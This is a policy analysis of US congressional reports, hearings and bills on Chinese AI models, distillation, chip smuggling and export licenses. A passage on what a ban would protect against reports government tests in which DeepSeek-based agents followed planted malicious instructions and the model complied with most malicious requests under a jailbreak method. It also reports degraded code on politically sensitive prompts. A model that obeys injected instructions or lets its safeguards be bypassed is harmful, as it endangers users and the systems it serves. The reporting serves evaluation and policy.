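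The committee was also inconsistent about the law. The report's summary calls the distillation "unlawful," but the body describes a violation of terms of service, which is normally a breach of contract rather than a crime. The majority's press release, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material, while the minority's, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely."

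For chips, the report uses an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 from Nvidia:

| Chip | Estimated number | When US rules began to restrict sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

The report says DeepSeek reportedly uses tens of thousands of chips that are "currently restricted." That is accurate but misleading, because a Chinese company could have bought five-sixths of them legally at some point. The US had restricted the H20s, which made up half of the total, only days before the report. Only the H100s would clearly suggest smuggling.

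As evidence of smuggling, the report says that Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The Reuters article it cites describes only fraud charges that news media had linked to Nvidia chips. The report also points out that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales, but less than 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue came from chips shipped there. That gap could hide diversion to China, or it could mean that multinational companies pay through Singapore for equipment they use elsewhere.

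The committee recommended tighter chip controls, rewards for people who report violations, location checks built into chips and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. It also feared being surprised by Chinese progress toward AGI, so it wanted officials to watch for that progress and prepare contingency plans. This was a more cautious response than that of the Commission, which proposed a race because of the same fear.

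### Chips and smuggling in the 2026 report

The second inquiry by the House Select Committee on the CCP covers the whole supply chain. Three of the eight findings in its report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), concern things China can obtain legally or through gaps in the rules. The first is chipmaking equipment, on which China spent $38 billion in 2024. China accounted for 70 percent of the Dutch company ASML's sales of one important type of machine that year, up from 26 percent in 2022.

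The second is licensed chips. The report warned that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Chinese companies and would use up memory and packaging capacity that American buyers needed. H200 sales were small in the following months, so that forecast looks too high, at least for 2026. The third is remote access. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion.

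The evidence on smuggling is stronger than it was in 2025 because the Justice Department has since brought several large cases. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) describes how the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels and put them on dummy servers for inspectors to find. In another case, warehouse workers relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. An indictment is still an accusation, and the total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Moolenaar cited estimates from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

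The report's claims about distillation repeat what American companies had disclosed that February. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported similar attacks on its Gemini models from China and elsewhere.

The committee added its own research on companies that resell access to American models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so Chinese users go through relay services that forward their requests from accounts elsewhere. One service, CloseAI, advertises distillation as a use and lists Alibaba, Tencent and Peking University among its customers. Another, Chatfire, supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day. This research is probably the most original part of either report, and it helps explain why closing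 individual accounts has not stopped distillation. But many relay customers just want to use Claude, so the size of the market does not show how much distillation takes place.

The report then infers, on much weaker grounds, that entities answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and answer because the relays' traffic runs over state-owned telecom networks. Most internet traffic in China uses those networks, and standard encryption prevents a carrier from reading it. The committee's concern is still reasonable, because the relay companies themselves can read what passes through their servers and Chinese law could compel them to hand it over.

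The report explains that "steal" in its title covers both plainly unlawful acts and conduct that existing law "does not always reach cleanly." To fill that gap, the committee asked Congress to treat distillation as a controlled transfer of technology whenever it involves false credentials, evades access controls or violates terms of service that forbid training a competing model. The last condition would let a private company change what export law covers by rewriting its terms of service.

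### Where the witnesses disagreed

The committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" on the day it released the report. All three witnesses considered distillation a real problem, but they disagreed with the members and with each other about how much it explains.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, came closest to the chairman's view. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, argued that Chinese models have trailed American ones by a suspiciously steady gap of about seven months. He thought copying would naturally produce such a gap, while independent research would be unlikely to. But the gap could also stay steady if Chinese developers learn from published research or have to wait for enough computing power. Mahmood acknowledged that the effect of distillation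 is "hard to estimate."

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called computing power the binding constraint and opposed any license for advanced AI chips to China (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). Distillation came fourth in his list of recommendations. Later evidence supports his ranking. In November 2026, after the Commerce Department moved against the use of American chips in data centers abroad, Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would stretch the time between major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

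Kyle Chan was the main dissenter from the report's claim that without Western equipment, chips and stolen model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry." In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) replied that distillation campaigns "do not fully explain" China's progress, because copying can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognize. Computing shortages had pushed the Chinese laboratories to find more efficient designs, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory that a model needs to process long texts.

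Chan also doubted that chip controls would work for long. He said they had slowed China but had also persuaded its leaders to build a supply chain that needs no American parts. Chinese chips made up about 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Chan cited Huawei's plan to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026 as a sign of progress. Moolenaar cited the same number as a sign of weakness, saying it amounted to less than a week of American production after adjusting for quality. They can both be right, because Huawei may be far behind Nvidia and still make enough chips to keep Chinese developers competitive. The dispute is therefore about whether a large American lead in chips produces a large lead in AI.

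Khanna asked whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, needed strengthening. Mahmood wanted it to receive $50 million to $100 million a year, and Chan agreed that its work was important, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). A better-funded center would also give American officials more to offer in an exchange of testing methods, although nobody at the hearing proposed the funding for that purpose.

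### From the distillation finding to the White House memo

A week after the hearing, on April 23, the White House adopted much of the committee's language. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The Next Web noted that the memo was a nonbinding policy statement, and Defense One (2026) reported that it did not name any companies.

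The timing suggests the committee had some influence. OpenAI had sent the committee its latest evidence in February. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor of a bill, introduced on April 15, that would make the executive branch identify and list the companies responsible for distillation attacks and let the president sanction them. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, the day before the memo.

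But the White House knew about distillation before the committee reported on it. According to Newsday, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025, three months before the committee's first report. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major response to complaints from Silicon Valley. The contents fit that account, because the memo includes OpenAI's request that the government work with industry on best practices and Anthropic's call for coordination between AI companies, cloud providers and policymakers. The memo did not commit the administration to two of the committee's requests: to consider prosecutions for industrial espionage, and to evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American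 companies may not supply with controlled goods without a license.

The committee's work therefore probably accompanied the memo more than it caused it, since the companies' disclosures prompted both. The committee gave those disclosures an official platform and made it more awkward for the White House to stay silent. Moolenaar himself made a modest claim, saying in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026) that the announcement "complements" the work in Congress.

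The memo affected diplomacy. On April 24 the State Department told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about the three Chinese companies and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article argues that the bill would give the president more leverage because it permits sanctions without requiring them, so he could threaten to punish the companies and then hold back if they stopped. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation might complicate Trump's visit to Beijing the following month.

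The committee's influence was limited when a recommendation, such as adding companies to the Entity List, threatened relations with China. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation. The White House was willing to share information with American companies, which did little to strain relations with China, but not to impose the penalty the committee wanted.

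### Objections to the committee's methods

Critics can fairly say that the committee relies too heavily on companies with an interest in the outcome. Disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the committee's evidence on distillation, and both companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security supports sanctions but also notes that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies under attack, and that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any Chinese laboratory. In the committee's defense, several competing companies reported the same pattern, and publishing their account records could teach attackers how to avoid detection. An assessment by government investigators would be more convincing, and the distillation bill would require one.

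The committee also uses guilt by association. The DeepSeek report mentions that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research has military applications, and that the company works in a government-subsidized technology district. Many American AI researchers could be described in similar terms. Such ties may justify a closer look at DeepSeek, but they are not evidence that it works for the Chinese military.

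Others object to the whole approach. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told another House committee that a cold war over AI benefits nobody "because people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better," as quoted in NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the distillation charge as a pretext for a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. The charge could still be true even if it is convenient for Washington. Chan's testimony partly supports Stoyanovich, but he also found that the controls had slowed Chinese developers.

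### What the committee says about talks with Beijing

Neither report recommends talks with China on AI safety. They instead propose diplomacy to persuade allies to match American controls and to work with countries such as Singapore to catch smugglers.

Moolenaar's public statements about bargaining with Beijing are mostly general. After Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year trade truce in late 2025, he told a conference hosted by the research company Kharon that Chinese leaders often "don't live up to their commitments" and that they "respond only to strength in negotiations." In June 2026 he said Beijing's professed desire for constructive relations was one of the promises it "will always break." Someone who believes this would reject trading chips for safety commitments, because the United States would give up the chips and get only a promise in return. The objection is weaker against an exchange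 of incident warnings, because if Beijing failed to send one, the United States would be little worse off than if it had no channel at all.

Moolenaar does not oppose all diplomacy, however. When China released the imprisoned pastor Ezra Jin in July 2026, Moolenaar thanked Trump for raising the case with Xi. It is much easier to confirm a prisoner's release than to check whether a Chinese laboratory has tested a model properly.

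In April 2026, the committee heard some arguments for talking with China about AI. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, pointed out that Anthropic had withheld its new Mythos model from the public because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical systems, and asked whether a Chinese developer would be as careful. Alperovitch replied that China already requires researchers to report software flaws to the government before they publish them. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, worried that the United States was giving up its role in international bodies that oversee AI. Chan wanted the two governments to consider common safety protocols and a channel for reporting suspicious use of AI models, since criminals could combine American and Chinese models to evade the safeguards on each. He warned that low trust would make this "a difficult uphill battle."

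## Bills to ban Chinese AI models

Congress has banned DeepSeek from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, but no federal law stops an American company from using a Chinese model to serve its private customers. Most of the pending bills would extend the ban to the rest of the government. A bill by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley would end almost all AI trade and joint research with China. It is the only one that would seriously interfere with talks between American and Chinese scientists about how to test AI.

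### Restrictions in force

State governments acted first. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on January 31, 2025, less than two weeks after the company released R1, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. SecurityWeek noted that June that some federal agencies had also imposed bans, and TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned* names the Commerce Department and the Navy. These bans apply only to government equipment.

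Congress followed with a ban in the defense bill enacted in December 2025. The annual defense bill has carried most of the successful federal legislation on AI since late 2022, according to Lawfare. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as recorded in AGORA, gave the defense secretary 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's systems and devices. The ban also covers AI from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from other companies High Flyer supports. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts, but they may use it for other customers.

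For other Chinese developers, the law only requires the secretary to consider a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the section as prohibiting systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in general, which is broader than the statute's wording. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military operations such as counterterrorism, or mission-critical work.

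Another part of the same law required the director of national intelligence to write standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). The standards must include exceptions for research and national security. This provision covers "the DeepSeek application" and its successors, while the Pentagon provision covers any AI the company develops. An intelligence agency that downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own computers could therefore argue that it was not using the application.

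The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since filled most of the remaining gap. In October 2026 it ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek technology from their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Because this is a departmental order and not a statute, the administration can withdraw it without congressional approval.

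### Bills on government use

In February 2025, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. That September, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* reported that the bill was not in the defense package, which was probably its only route to passage that year. The provisions Congress passed in December covered only the military and the intelligence agencies.

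The No Adversarial AI Act would cover every federal agency and every Chinese developer. Moolenaar introduced it in the House in June 2025, and Senators Rick Scott (R-Florida) and Gary Peters (D-Michigan) sponsored it in the Senate, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act*. A council that screens the government's technology suppliers would list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and update the list at least every 180 days.

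The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) remains a proposal. Its draft text would require agencies only to "review and consider" listed AI for exclusion and removal, although news coverage called it a ban. An agency head could also approve an exception for research, testing, counterterrorism, counterintelligence or mission-critical work. The agency head would have to notify the White House budget office and Congress in writing, but would not need their permission.

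Two proposals from 2026 are stricter and also cover products built on Chinese models. On October 1, Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act. According to Zhou, the bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern," or from buying software that relies on those models. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

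Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require a similar ban at the Pentagon. Zhou lists ten developers it covers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The section also applies to models that others have substantially derived from theirs, for example by fine-tuning or distillation.

The rule on derived models could affect well-known American products. Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion, built its Composer 2 product on Moonshot's Kimi model, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Current law lets the Pentagon buy such a product unless the secretary issues the optional guidance, but section 1651 would prohibit the purchase. Enforcement would be difficult because anyone can adapt and rename an open-weight model without disclosing where it came from.

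### Proposals aimed at companies

Lawmakers have been more cautious about restricting private use. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee went further on November 20 with a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which used the models for customer service, coding and inventory. Smalley (2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want a standard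 for disclosing where a model comes from, systematic testing of Chinese models and an American program to build open-weight alternatives. The bans would bind companies only if Congress made them law.

The distillation bill that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 targets Chinese developers and affects American users only indirectly. If the president blocked a developer's property, Americans generally could not pay or sign contracts with that developer. Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop downloads. Americans can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on the list.

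### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties

Hawley introduced the broadest measure on January 29, 2025, nine days after the release of R1. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) has four main prohibitions:

- **Imports.** After 180 days, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed in China.
- **Exports.** Nobody could export such technology to China. The definition includes chips and cloud computing services.
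- **Research.** Americans could not conduct AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body, and could not exchange information about AI research with them.
- **Investment.** Americans could not invest in or lend to Chinese companies that work on AI and assist the military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

An organization that broke the research rules could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Violators would also lose federal contracts and grants. The bill has no exception for research, testing or national security. Its definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions," which would cover many ordinary programs.

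Hawley wanted his bill to stop American research and money from helping China, according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* shows no further progress.

### Could a government institute test a Chinese model?

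Suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, wants to download a Chinese open-weight model and test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, then compare its testing methods with those of a state laboratory in China. The measures would treat these two steps differently.

| Measure | Status | Testing the model | Comparing methods with the Chinese laboratory |
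|---|---|---|---|
| State bans | In force | Allowed, because they do not bind federal agencies | Allowed |
| 2025 defense law | In force | Allowed, because it does not bind the Commerce Department | Allowed |
| DHS order | In force | Needs an exception for DeepSeek; allowed for other models | Allowed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Proposed | Allowed, with written notice if the department has excluded the model | Allowed |
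| China FIREWALL Act | Proposed | Probably allowed as security research | Allowed |
| Section 1651 | Proposed | Allowed, because it would bind only the Pentagon | Allowed |
| Distillation bill | Proposed | Allowed, unless sanctions block dealings with the developer | Allowed, unless sanctions cover the laboratory |
| Hawley's bill | Proposed | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden for individual staff |

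The Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from its devices by mid-2025, but in September its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. A Pentagon laboratory would need a waiver to do the same, although the defense law allows waivers for national security testing.

Most of these measures regulate the use of Chinese models, not conversations with Chinese scientists, so comparing methods with them is easier. The export rules on technical data would still apply.

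Hawley's bill could block both steps. Its import ban has no exception for government agencies and covers intellectual property as well as goods, so it would probably apply to a download. Its research rules bind any "United States person," a term whose definition does not name federal agencies. CAISI might therefore escape them, but its scientists are mostly American citizens and could be fined as individuals. Government lawyers could argue that Congress did not mean to punish officials for doing their jobs, or that it cannot stop the president's diplomacy in this way, but few scientists would want to risk a $1 million fine to test those arguments.

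### What a ban would protect against

Supporters of bans worry about data, censorship, hidden flaws and dependence on China. The concern about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's own app, not to a model that a company runs on American computers. Airbnb, for example, said it ran the few Chinese models it used only through approved providers based in the United States.

Running a model locally does not remove what its developer trained into it. In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of plainly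 malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These results are a good reason to keep DeepSeek away from sensitive government work, but they show weak safeguards rather than deliberate sabotage. An agency could reduce some of the risk with its own filters if it knew what to filter.

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with serious vulnerabilities when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the code. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An ordinary test of coding ability would probably have missed the flaw, which supports the joint report's argument that standard evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave.

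The government's 2026 evidence is mainly about how people could misuse Chinese models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released. An American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committees also warned that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

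A ban on American use would do little about this danger, because criminals and foreign governments could still download the model. In the fall of 2026, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese tool that reportedly ran on a DeepSeek model. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The time to prevent misuse is before publication, which gives Washington a reason to discuss release standards with Beijing.

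The committees compare dependence on Chinese models to dependence on telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. Access to Chinese models may become more restricted. Some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's best models. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer stops releasing new ones. The company depends on the developer only for future versions, and it may be able to switch to an American model in months.

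### The costs of a ban

The bans would mainly hurt American companies that build products with Chinese models. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower the cost of AI (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The joint report acknowledges that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

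But the savings depend on the task. In CAISI's 2025 tests, one small American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. The American model was closed, so a company that needed to modify the weights could not use it instead. American open-weight models are also improving. The startup Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first in October 2026.

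Bans could also leave Americans knowing less about Chinese AI. Zhou expects companies that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to avoid Chinese models even where the law allows them. Research exceptions would let government laboratories keep testing the models, but they would not replace what thousands of ordinary developers learn from daily use. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) opposes both a general ban and ignoring the security risks. That position fits the evidence better than either extreme, because the flaws CAISI found matter much more in a weapons program than in an app that recommends restaurants.

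Hawley's bill would do the most harm, because it would cut off research as well as products. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argue that it could damage American innovation and technical leadership. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and American researchers learn from them. Hawley could reply that China gains more from the exchange because it is behind. But a law with no exception for testing would make it harder for the United States to measure how far behind China is.

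### Offers the bills would take away

The president can still offer Beijing most of the US market for Chinese models. The defense law prevents him from allowing routine military use of DeepSeek, but Beijing had little reason to expect that. The China FIREWALL Act would close the civilian federal market to Chinese models and to American software built on them, and section 1651 would do much the same at the Pentagon. A ban in critical infrastructure would also close part of the private market. The president could still promise to keep the rest of that market open, but the promise would matter less to Beijing if it decided to limit foreign access to its models.

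The distillation bill would take away less, because it leaves the decision on sanctions to the president.

None of the bills on government use would stop the exchange of testing methods that the two governments agreed to in 2026. Hawley's bill probably would, and it would also end chip sales and market access for Chinese models. A president could still promise to limit American AI development and could probably send a basic warning about an incident, but one with technical details might count as a forbidden transfer of research information. The bill expires with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, so Hawley would have to reintroduce it.

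## The 2025 fight over chip licenses

Most of the bills against Chinese models would leave the president free to allow sales of American chips to China, and in 2025 Trump began to use that freedom in trade talks. His administration restricted the H20 in April, allowed it again in July during negotiations over rare earths, considered allowing Blackwell chips in October and approved the H200 in December. China hawks in Congress objected to each proposed sale but did not stop any that Trump had decided to allow. His own advisers seem to have had more influence than the hawks on his decision to drop the idea of selling Blackwell chips.

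### The H20 ban and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export its H20 chip to China, according to Nvidia (2025). Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that the restriction had no end date and also covered a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. The H20's high-speed connections to other chips raised concern that Chinese buyers could link many of them into a supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

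Moolenaar strongly supported the ban. Hawks had gotten it without passing a law, so no law prevented Trump from reversing it. On July 14, shortly after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the administration had promised to grant licenses for the H20, which it had restricted three months earlier on security grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, played down the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and linked the decision to a deal on rare earths, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. Rare earths are metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and China dominates their supply.

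In a July 18 letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar argued that officials should compare the H20 with the chips China could make in large numbers, not with Nvidia's better chips (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while he expected American companies to install more than 14 million AI chips. Those totals don't account for how powerful each chip is, but they suggest that Huawei could not quickly replace Nvidia. Moolenaar asked how many H20s would go to China, who would get them and what had changed since the ban.

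According to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, he agreed in a July 22 speech that selling H20s spread American technology and earned money for research. He objected because he thought the military risk mattered more.

Some Democrats objected to the bargaining itself. Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that allies might see export controls as "negotiating leverage." In their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), they said Washington would then find it harder to persuade those allies to adopt their own controls. Schumer, Warren and three other Democratic senators also wrote to Lutnick, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

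The letters did not bring back the ban. Democrats also wanted Huang to testify, but Axios reported in September that no Republicans supported the request. A spokesperson for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who wanted tighter chip controls, said the senator trusted Trump's judgment on China.

### The revenue share and Moolenaar's counteroffer

In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. At the end of the month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). A few Chinese customers had licenses by then, but Nvidia had recorded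 no new H20 revenue from China.

Beijing was partly responsible for the lack of sales. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers to put location tracking in exported chips. The tracking proposal, which Congress had not passed, may therefore have discouraged H20 sales more than the letters did, although Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei.

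On August 25, Moolenaar sent Lutnick a counteroffer, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Each year, the intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip China could make in commercial quantities. Commerce would then allow sales of American chips that were only slightly better. It would also hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's, counting both the chips China made and those it bought. The same technical threshold would apply to remote access.

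The two limits would have worked against each other. As Chinese chips improved, American companies could have sold better ones, but growing Chinese production would have used up more of the 10 percent. Moolenaar later put the US share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent, which would have made China's limit about 7.5 percent of the world total. If China already had more than that, Commerce could not have approved any chip sales. The department did not adopt the plan.

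### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

Hawks then tried legislation. In September, Banks and Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), included a statement that Commerce should refuse licenses for the most powerful chips. It set the threshold at a "total processing power" of 4,800, which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with their precision. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 just under 2,400.

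The binding part of the proposal gave American buyers priority. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a separate bill introduced in November without the statement on refusals, a company seeking a license to sell data center chips to a Chinese buyer would have to certify that:

1. it had announced the chips publicly and given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them;
2. it had given preference to any American who asked for some or all of the chips and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days;
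3. it had no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip, and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one, or reducing production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months;
4. it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

Commerce would have to refuse any application without this certification, and could still refuse one with it. The bill also covered the H20, because of the chip's fast memory, and sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. However, a Chinese company could still have rented chips from a Malaysian data center owner.

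The backlog test was the strictest part. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios said he saw no shortage of chips, and Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve others, as quoted in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. If they were right, American buyers would rarely have used their priority and the law would have cost Nvidia little. But on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia told investors that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year. The Senate bill specifically counted information given to investors as evidence of a foreseeable backlog. If it had been law by then, Nvidia would have found it very hard to certify an H200 sale to China.

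Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that buyers would offer less for chips that an American could take at the last minute, that foreign competitors could exploit the public notices, and that regulators could easily second-guess a company's prediction about future backlogs. The Senate bill partly addressed the concern about notices because it would not have made sellers reveal customers, prices or delivery dates, but the House version had no such protection. The concern about predictions is harder to answer, since chip supply depends on factories that Nvidia does not own.

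Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, although Microsoft's finance chief had told investors in October 2025 that the company was short of power and space rather than chips. They may have supported it partly because another provision would have let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license. To qualify, companies would have had to keep most of their computing power in the United States and meet ownership and security rules.

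### Blackwell and the Busan meeting

The Senate passed its defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on October 9, according to Mondaq. Trump was due to meet Xi in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later. He had hinted for months that he might let China buy a downgraded Blackwell chip. On October 29 he called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). After the meeting he said China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, but "We're not talking about the Blackwell."

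Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* that Trump wanted to discuss Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told him the sales would strengthen China's AI data centers and threaten national security. Lutnick and US trade representative Jamieson Greer, who had both helped lead the trade talks, also opposed the request. Facing nearly united opposition from his top advisers, Trump did not raise the subject.

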